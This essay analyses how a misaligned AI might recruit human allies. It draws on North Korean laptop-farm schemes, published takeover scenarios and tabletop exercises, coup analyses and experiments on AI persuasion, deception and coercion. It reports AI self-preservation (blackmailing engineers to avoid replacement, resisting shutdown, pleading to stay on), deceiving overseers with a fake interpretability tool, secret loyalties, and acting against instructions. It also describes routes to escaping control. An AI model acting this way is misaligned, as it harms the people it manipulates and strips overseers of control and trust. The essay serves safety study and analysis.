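North Korea places its programmers in remote jobs at US companies under stolen or borrowed American identities. The company mails a work laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid host there connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many of these laptops a laptop farm. The US Treasury put the revenue from these schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

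Court cases show that little of this money reached the American helpers. The Justice Department disclosed what four hosts had earned when they pleaded guilty in November 2025, and later cases provide more figures.

| Helpers | Their pay | What the scheme took in | What they knew, on the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men whom prosecutors charged in Georgia | $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397 | About $1.28 million | The workers were abroad. |
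| Erick Prince | More than $89,000 | More than $943,000 | The workers were abroad and used false or stolen identities. |
| Christina Chapman | $176,850 | More than $17 million | At first, according to her lawyers, not how serious or illegal the work was. |
| Kejia Wang and five others | Nearly $700,000 in all | More than $5 million | Wang knew that a former classmate in the scheme was North Korean. |

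Chapman ran one of the largest farms from her home in Arizona. WYSU's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025) reports that a stranger found her LinkedIn page in 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. Her lawyers said she later understood she was doing wrong but continued, to help pay for her mother's cancer treatment. She helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies. In October 2023, investigators found more than 90 laptops in her home, with notes matching each one to a company and a false employee, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and, Fortune (2025) reports, ordered her to repay what she had charged the North Koreans, about 1% of the scheme's revenue.

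The three men in the Georgia case let the workers use their names, and two of them took drug tests for the workers. One of the men, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier at the time and received a year in prison. In the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the prosecutor said the reward had seemed to them like "easy money".

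Most of these helpers knew they were deceiving an employer. Officials have not claimed that the Georgia men or Prince knew they were working for North Korea. The recruiters often have a cover story. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning from October 2026 that they pose as East Asians who temporarily need a presence in the United States, or as Eastern Europeans who have fled the war in Ukraine. Recruiters have also discussed where best to meet Americans "facing financial stress". Helpers like these fall between knowing and unwitting allies. They know about the fraud but not who profits from it, and their own guilt gives them a reason not to ask.

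Wang knew more. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet the organisers, including the classmate. He then managed at least five hosts in the United States and received nine years in prison.

Laptop hosting stayed hidden for much longer than arson did, because a fire brings the police at once and neighbours see nothing to report when someone keeps laptops at home. Chapman worked for about three years before her home was searched, and Wang's group worked for about as long before agents searched eight locations in October 2024. In October 2026, prosecutors charged two men who they say had hosted laptops since 2019. The month before, agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices.

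An AI would be in much the same position as the North Korean programmers. It could do a remote employee's work but would lack an address, a face and a legal identity, all of which Americans have been selling to the programmers. The FBI's warning lists people who appear on camera, sit job interviews, and supply fingerprints or urine samples for someone else. The helpers' share comes out of wages from the companies they deceive, so an AI that could hold down a remote job could pay its helpers the same way, without stealing anything first. But it would have to build its own network, without North Korea's years of practice and state resources.

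### From individual traitors to factions

Ames could give the Soviets the names of the CIA's sources, but he could not make the CIA side with them. Mir Jafar commanded troops, so he could keep them out of the battle at Plassey. An AI that wanted a faction's open protection would need someone who commanded others, as Mir Jafar did, or a group that decided together to accept its offer. Any member of that group could report the offer to the authorities. Espionage cases provide little evidence about how such a group would decide, because a spy normally hides the recruitment from colleagues instead of asking them to join.

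Spies and hired helpers could still let an AI go longer without a faction. Earl and Wang each became a recruiter and built a small organisation whose members didn't need to know its purpose. The members shared no cause beyond pay and would not have defended an AI against a government. But an AI in hiding might at first need only bank accounts, rented servers and people to run errands, which such helpers could provide.

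More than 100 companies also helped North Korea unknowingly by paying salaries through Wang's scheme. One was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and someone overseas used its laptop to open files under US export controls. Exposure may not end this kind of help, even though a company can dismiss a false employee. Greig reports that some of the workers, once discovered, threatened to leak company data unless they received large payments. Others sent paid Americans to make the threats in person.

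## Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

A step-by-step account of an AI takeover has to specify who helps the AI, when they help, and what they think they are doing. Shulman names many possible partners but doesn't put them in order. Several published stories do, and in most of them the AI relies on people who never find out whom they helped.

### Who helps the AI

*AI 2027* is the scenario with the most detailed politics. In September 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging work on its own alignment. The safety team wants to stop using it, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government and the company set up a joint committee. The scenario has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

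In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns from the company's emails and chats what would alarm the committee and what would reassure it. It makes sure the committee finds nothing alarming and provides plenty of reassurance, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom. By December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to it directly, and most people with access do so for hours every day. Agent-5 slants its advice and trades favours, for instance by suggesting what a senator might want in return for going along with a plan.

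Agent-5 could attempt an open coup at this stage, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Its plot depends on helpers who don't know they are part of it. Yet the most important help came from the committee's vote, before Agent-5 existed. Fear of China strongly influenced that vote, and Agent-4 would have lost if two members had voted the other way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe persuading the committee as fairly easy for Agent-5, because the members had mostly made up their minds months before. One reader estimated a more than one in ten chance that Washington would have kept racing without any manipulation.

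Agent-5 also never has to approach a foreign power. AI 2027 argues that a misaligned AI could escape its data centre but would probably stay, because somebody would eventually notice the escape. An AI that its developer already trusts can reach a president through official channels.

The rest of the race ending depends on a deal between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. The two AIs agree to share the future and present the agreement to both governments as a peace treaty. Both governments are unwitting allies, because each believes its AI is negotiating on its behalf. The AIs jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and eventually kills everyone. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) thinks misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate in this way even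 if they had different goals.

In the slowdown ending, the committee has Agent-4 shut down, and OpenBrain builds systems that stay under the committee's control. The Chinese AI is still misaligned but is now weaker than the American systems. It makes a secret bargain with the American side and betrays its own government, which falls. Here a human faction benefits from a deal with a misaligned AI, but only because the faction has a stronger AI of its own.

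Rivalry between the same two countries contributes even more to the AI's takeover in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025). The story imagines an AI called U3 whose developer ignores warning signs because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 secretly takes control of the developer's computers, then tricks the United States and China into a war and releases engineered diseases. The two governments help U3 by fighting each other, even though it recruits neither.

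The helpers are more ordinary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In its central story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, steals money and gets people to work for it. These early helpers do the kind of work that North Korea already pays Americans to do. Sable later causes an epidemic that makes societies depend on AI for treatments and labour.

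The AI has the most human helpers in a story from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on research projects. A company called MegaAI develops an assistant, Friendlyface, that gives excellent advice on health, careers and marriages. The safety team gets four weeks to prove that it is deceptive, fails, and loses the argument about releasing it. Soon the company's managers depend on it too. The finance chief admits to reading and sending the emails Friendlyface writes each morning, sometimes without knowing who they are for. Officials worry about the company's power but would rather have it in the United States than in China. Friendlyface turns to coercion only late in the story, when stubborn opponents lose their jobs, go to prison or die in staged accidents.

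| Plot | Who helps | How the AI gets their help | When | Would it fail without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Managers, officials and military leaders | Useful advice, faked evidence, traded favours | While people can still switch it off | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The American side | The Chinese AI offers to betray its government | After both countries have superintelligent AI | The bargain would, but this AI never takes over. |
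| Clymer | The American and Chinese governments | Deception that leads them into war | After it controls its developer's computers | Perhaps not, since the diseases do most of the damage. |
| Sable | People who work for it after it escapes | Money and persuasion | Early, before it has robots | Probably, until machines can replace them |
| Friendlyface | Customers, managers and officials | A product that people love, then threats | From its release onwards | Yes |

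In the race ending and the Friendlyface story, the AI already has a respectable place in the economy and its helpers have ordinary reasons for wanting it to keep that place, so nobody has to be persuaded to side with it against other people. Shulman describes a different case, in which a lagging state knowingly shelters an escaped AI. The stories' writers may have found such a bargain hard to make believable, or they may have had a different kind of AI in mind. The plots alone don't show which kind of alliance would be easier to form.

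An older proposal, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes an AI that secretly rules one country through human puppets while it builds robots. It would secretly advise the ruler in a dictatorship like North Korea, or work through an elected figurehead in a democracy. The plan's two weak points are that the country would be most exposed to foreign attack while the robots were still being built, and that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries.

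### A shutdown that came too late

In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 goes smoothly. In the group's later version, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind it.

In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs and decide what each will do next, so people other than the writer can change the plot. One exercise in Washington started from *AI 2027*, and its players included prominent AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players had as clear a warning as they could have hoped for, and they agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged the servers.

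The players thought they had still lost. They had taken a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. In their discussion at the end of the game, most agreed that this AI could probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and rebuild its power by manipulating people, by hacking or in some way they hadn't thought of. One player later pointed out that they had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

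The useful finding is the delay in shutting the AI down. A written scenario can have governments do this in one line, but the players had to arrange it and discovered how much could happen in the meantime. Their conclusion that they had lost is weaker evidence, because they reached it by discussion and didn't act out the AI's recovery. That conclusion would also depend on whether the players expected a superintelligent AI to win people over, and more sceptical players might have called the same position a win.

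A different design could test recruitment itself. Separate teams could play a lagging state, a failing company and a faction within the leading government, each with its own private goals. The AI's team could write to any of them under a false name. Organisers could run the game many times, replacing the AI with a criminal gang in half the games, to measure how often teams accepted help and whether that depended on who offered it. Players would still have nothing real to lose, so they might accept deals that a minister would refuse.

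### When a person plans the coup

The helpers in most of these stories want ordinary things like profit or national security. Someone who wanted to seize power personally would have a stronger reason to put an AI in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers what such a person could do with AIs better than top human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

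Even dictators currently need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Forethought argues that AI could remove this protection by replacing them with a workforce loyal only to the person at the top. In one example, tension with a rival country leads a military to rush robot soldiers into service. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first if they conflict.

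Such loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive could have the company's AIs build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AIs. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until it reached the systems that run the military. Researchers have produced small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

Forethought's remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AIs for themselves. This group could use the AIs to plan a coup, develop weapons without human staff who might reveal the work, or hack robots that the army already owns. The group might not need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because these could keep other forces from intervening.

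All of this makes the plotter less dependent on people and more dependent on AI. Forethought notes in passing that people might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned AIs, and that the coup might succeed until the AIs took power themselves. A participant in an online discussion of the report argued that this could be easy, because the plotter has to trust the AIs to seize power but can't get people to watch them, since most people would oppose the plot. If the AIs then handed over power as instructed, the participant would take it as a sign that they had been aligned all along.

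Another participant doubted that a handover would prove much, because a misaligned AI that had used people to take over one country might keep using them while it gathered more power abroad. The first participant agreed, and wondered whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover if the AIs were certain to end up in control and kept the leader only for diplomatic convenience. It would be an AI takeover if people could no longer reverse the AIs' control, even if the leader still gave speeches and believed the orders were his own.

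In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of OpenBrain fears in July 2027 that the government will push him aside. He doesn't dare ask his engineers to build secret loyalties into the company's AIs, so he discusses the idea with a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He becomes more convinced as they talk. He tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating insider threats, and they give him the remaining access he needs. Copies of Agent-3 then secretly train the company's other AIs to serve him.

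The government sets up its committee a few months later, too late to matter. The President merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rivals' chief executives suspect a hidden loyalty and have their own AIs audit Agent-5, which is by then capable enough to fool the tests. Officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy. A friendly candidate wins the 2028 election, and OpenBrain's chief executive becomes the real ruler behind a powerless president. Only a handful of people had to act improperly, and they thought they were helping to catch spies.

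The AI Futures Project team guessed that, assuming there is no AI takeover, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. The story also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. Its writers admit that these two assumptions are hard to reconcile, since a chief executive who can't inspect the AI's goals can't be sure that it is loyal to him.

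The AI Futures Project adds that a takeover by a chief executive with a loyal AI would look basically the same from outside as one in which the AI exploits him and later turns on him. With very little change to the plot, a misaligned Agent-3 could encourage him in those unrecorded conversations and then train its successors to serve itself. It would have gained an ally who switched off the monitoring, and it would never have had to make him an offer. The AI Futures Project hopes that this uncertainty will deter people from attempting such a takeover. It might, but a man who already expects the government to take his company could decide to take the risk anyway.

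Fear of coups could add to the danger. In the discussion of the report, someone warned that leaders who took the risk seriously might install their own supporters at AI companies or race even faster, so that any coup would favor them. An AI looking for a faction to serve would then find several competing for its help.

### Could allies get an AI past the armed forces?

An AI trying to rule by force would eventually have to deal with armies. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that this would be far harder than Shulman, Cotra and others suggest. As commander of a US military company, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

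In Steckler's analysis, an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces not to fight back. He considers the first unlikely because of the size and habits of the US military. It has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is mostly guarded, kept off the internet and operated by human crews. Most of its "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto launchers. The military also adopts new technology slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He therefore doubts that competition with China would suddenly make the military dependent on AI.

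An AI would, by definition, need human help to get forces not to fight. It could threaten, extort or coax political and military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, but this would work only if the people under them obeyed. It could also gain control of something dangerous enough that nobody dared to resist, such as the nuclear arsenal.

Steckler's facts about equipment make human allies more valuable to an AI. An AI that can't hack a tank could still use it if the crew were on its side, and an AI allied with a state could benefit from that state's entire army. At Plassey, Mir Jafar only had to keep his troops out of the battle. If a modern general told his forces to let an AI take over, some would refuse because the order would be illegal and bizarre. They would be much more likely to obey an order that looked routine, such as one to stay away from a data centre while the courts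 decided whether the government could close it. The officers who obeyed might think they were defending the law.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published ten days before Steckler's essay, also describes human soldiers as a safeguard today, because officers and troops are expected to use their own judgment in rare cases. Torges worries that as autonomous systems replace them, a single hack, insider or misaligned system could subvert a decisive part of the force. He recommends safeguards like those that protect nuclear weapons, including checks that orders are genuine and limits on how many weapons any one commander or system can reach.

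Those measures would do less against an AI that had won over the commander, because the orders would be genuine. Torges also proposes requiring more than one person to approve the use of force, or letting subordinates refuse illegal orders. Either would help against a commander under an AI's influence, but he expects leaders to resist them because they limit leaders' power. Steckler and Torges mainly differ in emphasis. If armed forces change as slowly as Steckler expects, an AI will need many soldiers to cooperate for a long time, whereas in the forces Torges fears, winning over one person at the top could be enough.

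Allies would also bring new problems. Suppose an AI's helpers know what it is, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The AI then has an 82% chance of staying secret with 10 helpers, 36% with 50 and less than 2% with 200. Unwitting helpers are safer because they have less to reveal, but they may stop when an order makes no sense to them. Governments could freeze an AI's bank accounts, and a country that openly sheltered it could face sanctions or a blockade. A critic of takeover stories compared such an AI to Vladimir Putin, who runs a large state but still struggles to impose his will on his neighbours.

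Allies also cannot do much about the time it takes to build things. An official won over by an AI might speed up an order for robot soldiers, but somebody still has to manufacture them, train people to maintain them and replace what the army already has. Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime. The race ending of *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having superintelligent AIs run the factories.

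### Long plots and many routes

Steckler grants that a superintelligent AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. This is easy to miss in a story because the writer makes every step succeed.

But an AI could also try more than one plot. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) makes this point with a method from computer security. An attack graph shows the intermediate goals an attacker might reach and which of them lead to others, so analysts don't have to assume the attacker will take one particular path. If an AI could try three entirely separate plots like the one above, the chance that at least one worked would be about 29%. In practice, plots share steps, and a government that discovered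 one would watch for the rest, so the true figure would be lower.

In Morgan S's graph, a misaligned AI begins with a small unmonitored copy of itself inside its developer, then expands, steals money and gets more computing power, all with fairly little risk of detection. Morgan S guesses that it would then attack with an engineered disease, which would avoid a battle with the armies that Steckler describes. It would need physical work done, and could either persuade a few carefully chosen people to do it or hack suitable machinery. If each option independently had a 50% chance of working, having both would raise the chance of getting past this step to 75%. Human allies might therefore matter even if the AI had another option. Morgan S thinks the risk that an ally would expose the AI is hard to quantify.

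Scenarios that end in human extinction require robots earlier than scenarios in which an AI rules through human partners, because without people the AI needs robots to keep its electricity running. Writing out the steps in order makes such dependencies visible, while a list of the AI's abilities would not.

Critics can also find steps that a scenario leaves out. Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that AI 2027 transforms what the AIs can do while people's defences barely improve. Any comparison of an AI's allies with its opponents has the same problem, since the opponents could have AI advisers to warn them about suspicious offers.

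The accuracy of a scenario's early predictions is weak evidence about its ending. Steckler acknowledges that some writers foresaw how the first cases of AI systems escaping control would unfold. But those events took place on computers, while the later steps require armies and governments to cooperate. Writers also choose plots for reasons other than likelihood. The Friendlyface team wrote that their story was not a prediction. They wanted to raise awareness, and were partly inspired by accounts of how the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* had changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war.

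## Experiments on persuasion, negotiation and coercion

Nearly every scenario in which people help an AI assumes that the AI can talk them into helping. Researchers have tested several of the skills this would take, usually one at a time. The persuasion experiments used paid volunteers, while most tests of bargaining and blackmail used simulated people or other AIs.

### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved participants about 9 points closer to the model's position than a control group, or about 15 points among those who initially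 opposed it. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them facts, or what looked like facts. A model told to provide information and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. Shulman expected an AI to tailor its arguments using stolen information, but these models had only people's demographics, politics and stated reasons for their views.

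Small models can be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would change a listener's mind most. Using it to choose replies made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. An AI hiding on rented servers could use the same method.

The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

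In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models during real election campaigns. The models argued for a candidate in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election, or took a side in a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Three to five rounds of conversation changed people's preferences more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

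More recent models outperform skilled people at persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. The 6,923 people whom the models and humans tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
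|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

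The AI's lead came from the amount it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI trying to pass as a person would have to accept similar limits, so it might be only as persuasive as a champion debater, though it could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

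When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would probably have to stay in touch, as intelligence officers do with their agents. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

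### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an AI without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get them to act. The study recruited 14,779 British adults, and a model spent about seven minutes urging some of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Participants who had talked with the model about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

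The models and instructions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Facts about the issue changed opinions most, but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Asking for a small commitment and then a larger one worked better than facts. Burkett describes a similar progression, in which an agent starts by handing over a telephone directory. A mixture of all the techniques got the most signatures.

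The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If recruitment works the same way, an AI would do better to look for people whose goals are already close to its own than to convert its opponents.

In the first petition experiment, the AI persuaded many participants to sign but got very little extra work out of them. Participants could also click on a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the campaign. Those who had talked to the AI about the campaign made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

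AI has also beaten professional fundraisers. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, while conversations with canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

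### Making and breaking alliances

Allies have to agree on terms and then decide whether to keep them. Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, tests both. Players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, so anyone can break a promise before the others can react. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played it about as well as people do. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credited Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. A sister program, Diplodocus, impressed expert players in a version of the game that forbids talking, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

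Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other. In one test, a model played Turkey with every other country as its enemy and had one phase of talks to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But a single small model played all the other countries, and it may be easier to fool than a person.

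In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games of conquest, each against three AI players. Every player had a secret objective, could see only part of the map and could make private, non-binding deals. The researchers then had AIs play from the same starting positions without people.

| | People | Average AI player | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
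|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises of military support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Negotiations in which the player tried to deceive | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People and the average AI did not differ significantly in how often they kept agreements. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest AI player, kept significantly more of its agreements than people did, even though it tried to deceive its partners in almost a third of its negotiations. A partner who judged it by its record would have found it fairly trustworthy. The researchers detected the deception by reading the models' private reasoning, which partners could not see.

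In one game, a player called Yellow successfully used divide and rule. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, who pretended to forgive it and used its help again. On turn 17 Yellow attacked Blue and won.

In further games between AIs, dealing with several rivals at once helped a player win, as did lying to them. An average AI player won 22.2% of the games. This fell to 16.7% when the researchers told it to deal with only one partner, and to 12.3% when they barred it from negotiating. Telling it to deceive when necessary raised its share of wins to 32.7%. But everyone in the game knew that only one player could win and that any ally might turn on them, whereas a government that thinks it is renting out servers has no such warning.

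When AI players aren't told to be ruthless, they tend to cooperate more than people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing, according to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and one did so in every round. These models had no known hidden aims, so their cooperation is weak evidence about a misaligned AI, which could cooperate only for as long as that was useful.

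Researchers have rarely studied how such coalitions form. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls the subject conspicuously absent from work on language models in games, most of which involves two players. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which AIs played the deception game Among Us, leaves mixed groups of people and AIs to future research.

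### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails to test whether it would use coercion. According to Anthropic's description of the test, quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

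Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, whereas in a real company it could have argued its case first. Anthropic said the results did not show how models typically behave.

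Because the engineer was fictional, the test measured whether a model would make a threat, not whether anyone would give in. A real engineer might confess to the affair, tell the security team or speed up the model's replacement. The CIA's poor experience with blackmailed agents is better evidence of how people respond to blackmail.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. It attributes earlier models' blackmail mostly to a gap in training. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model could not send emails or take other actions. The researchers think that, in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do.

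In the researchers' experiments, training an older model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the AI's reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and probably carries over better to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A perfect score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that a model would not coerce people in some other way.

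In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misconduct in recent models from six developers. In some simulations, models coached people to disclose confidential information. In another, GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment from his investors. It sometimes helped him, but in one run it passed facts from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop.

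In both cases a model took part in a conflict between people without being asked to, and turned to some of them to act against others. Neither model was trying to gain power, and warning victims of fraud may be admirable, but a misaligned AI could use the same skill for worse ends. The people in these simulations were fictional and the researchers were searching for failures, so the results can't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

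### When a machine asks to stay on

An AI could also try to prevent a shutdown by asking for mercy. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* with 85 people in Germany, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid.

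Of the 43 people who heard a robot plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on. Only one of the 42 who heard no plea did so. People who switched the robot off despite the plea hesitated for an average of 10 seconds, compared with fewer than 5 for those who heard none. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious, surprised or afraid of pressing something wrong. People were no more likely to leave the robot on if it had chatted about its tastes and told jokes than if it had stuck to its tasks.

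These students had no reason to switch the robot off and lost nothing by leaving it on. People seem to behave differently under instructions. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck's team repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock when an experimenter urged them on, although many felt uncomfortable and pitied it. An engineer with orders to shut down a data centre is more like Bartneck's participants. A plea might work better on someone with a choice, such as an official deciding whether to give the order.

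*It was Tragic* (2025) summarises an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which people who liked robots were more willing to obey one that asked to stay switched on. The petitions also did best with people who were already sympathetic. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest that some users may care far more about a chatbot they have talked to for months than participants did about the robot.

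Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research on six companion chatbot apps, five of which used emotional pressure when users said goodbye. One tactic was to tell users that the chatbot needed them. Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* reports that in an experiment with 3,300 adults, such replies increased engagement after goodbye by up to 14 times. But some participants felt angry, guilty or uneasy, and an AI that provoked those feelings in a human helper might lose that person's help.

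### An experiment closer to recruitment

None of these studies asked anyone to do something disloyal at serious risk to themselves. The participants in the persuasion experiments risked at most a few pounds, and nobody would have blamed them for signing a petition or giving to charity. Someone who copies an AI's weights out of a laboratory betrays their colleagues, risks losing their career and going to prison, and has to keep the theft secret. The studies also tested people one at a time, whereas a company or a ministry usually decides after several people have discussed an offer.

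The studies also didn't measure how many people would report an AI that tried to recruit them. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help an AI and one in 100 would report it. If the AI approached people one after another, it would have only about a 9% chance of finding a helper before somebody reported it. If only one in 1,000 would report it, the chance would be 50%. A very persuasive AI could therefore be a poor recruiter if most of the people it failed to persuade reported it.

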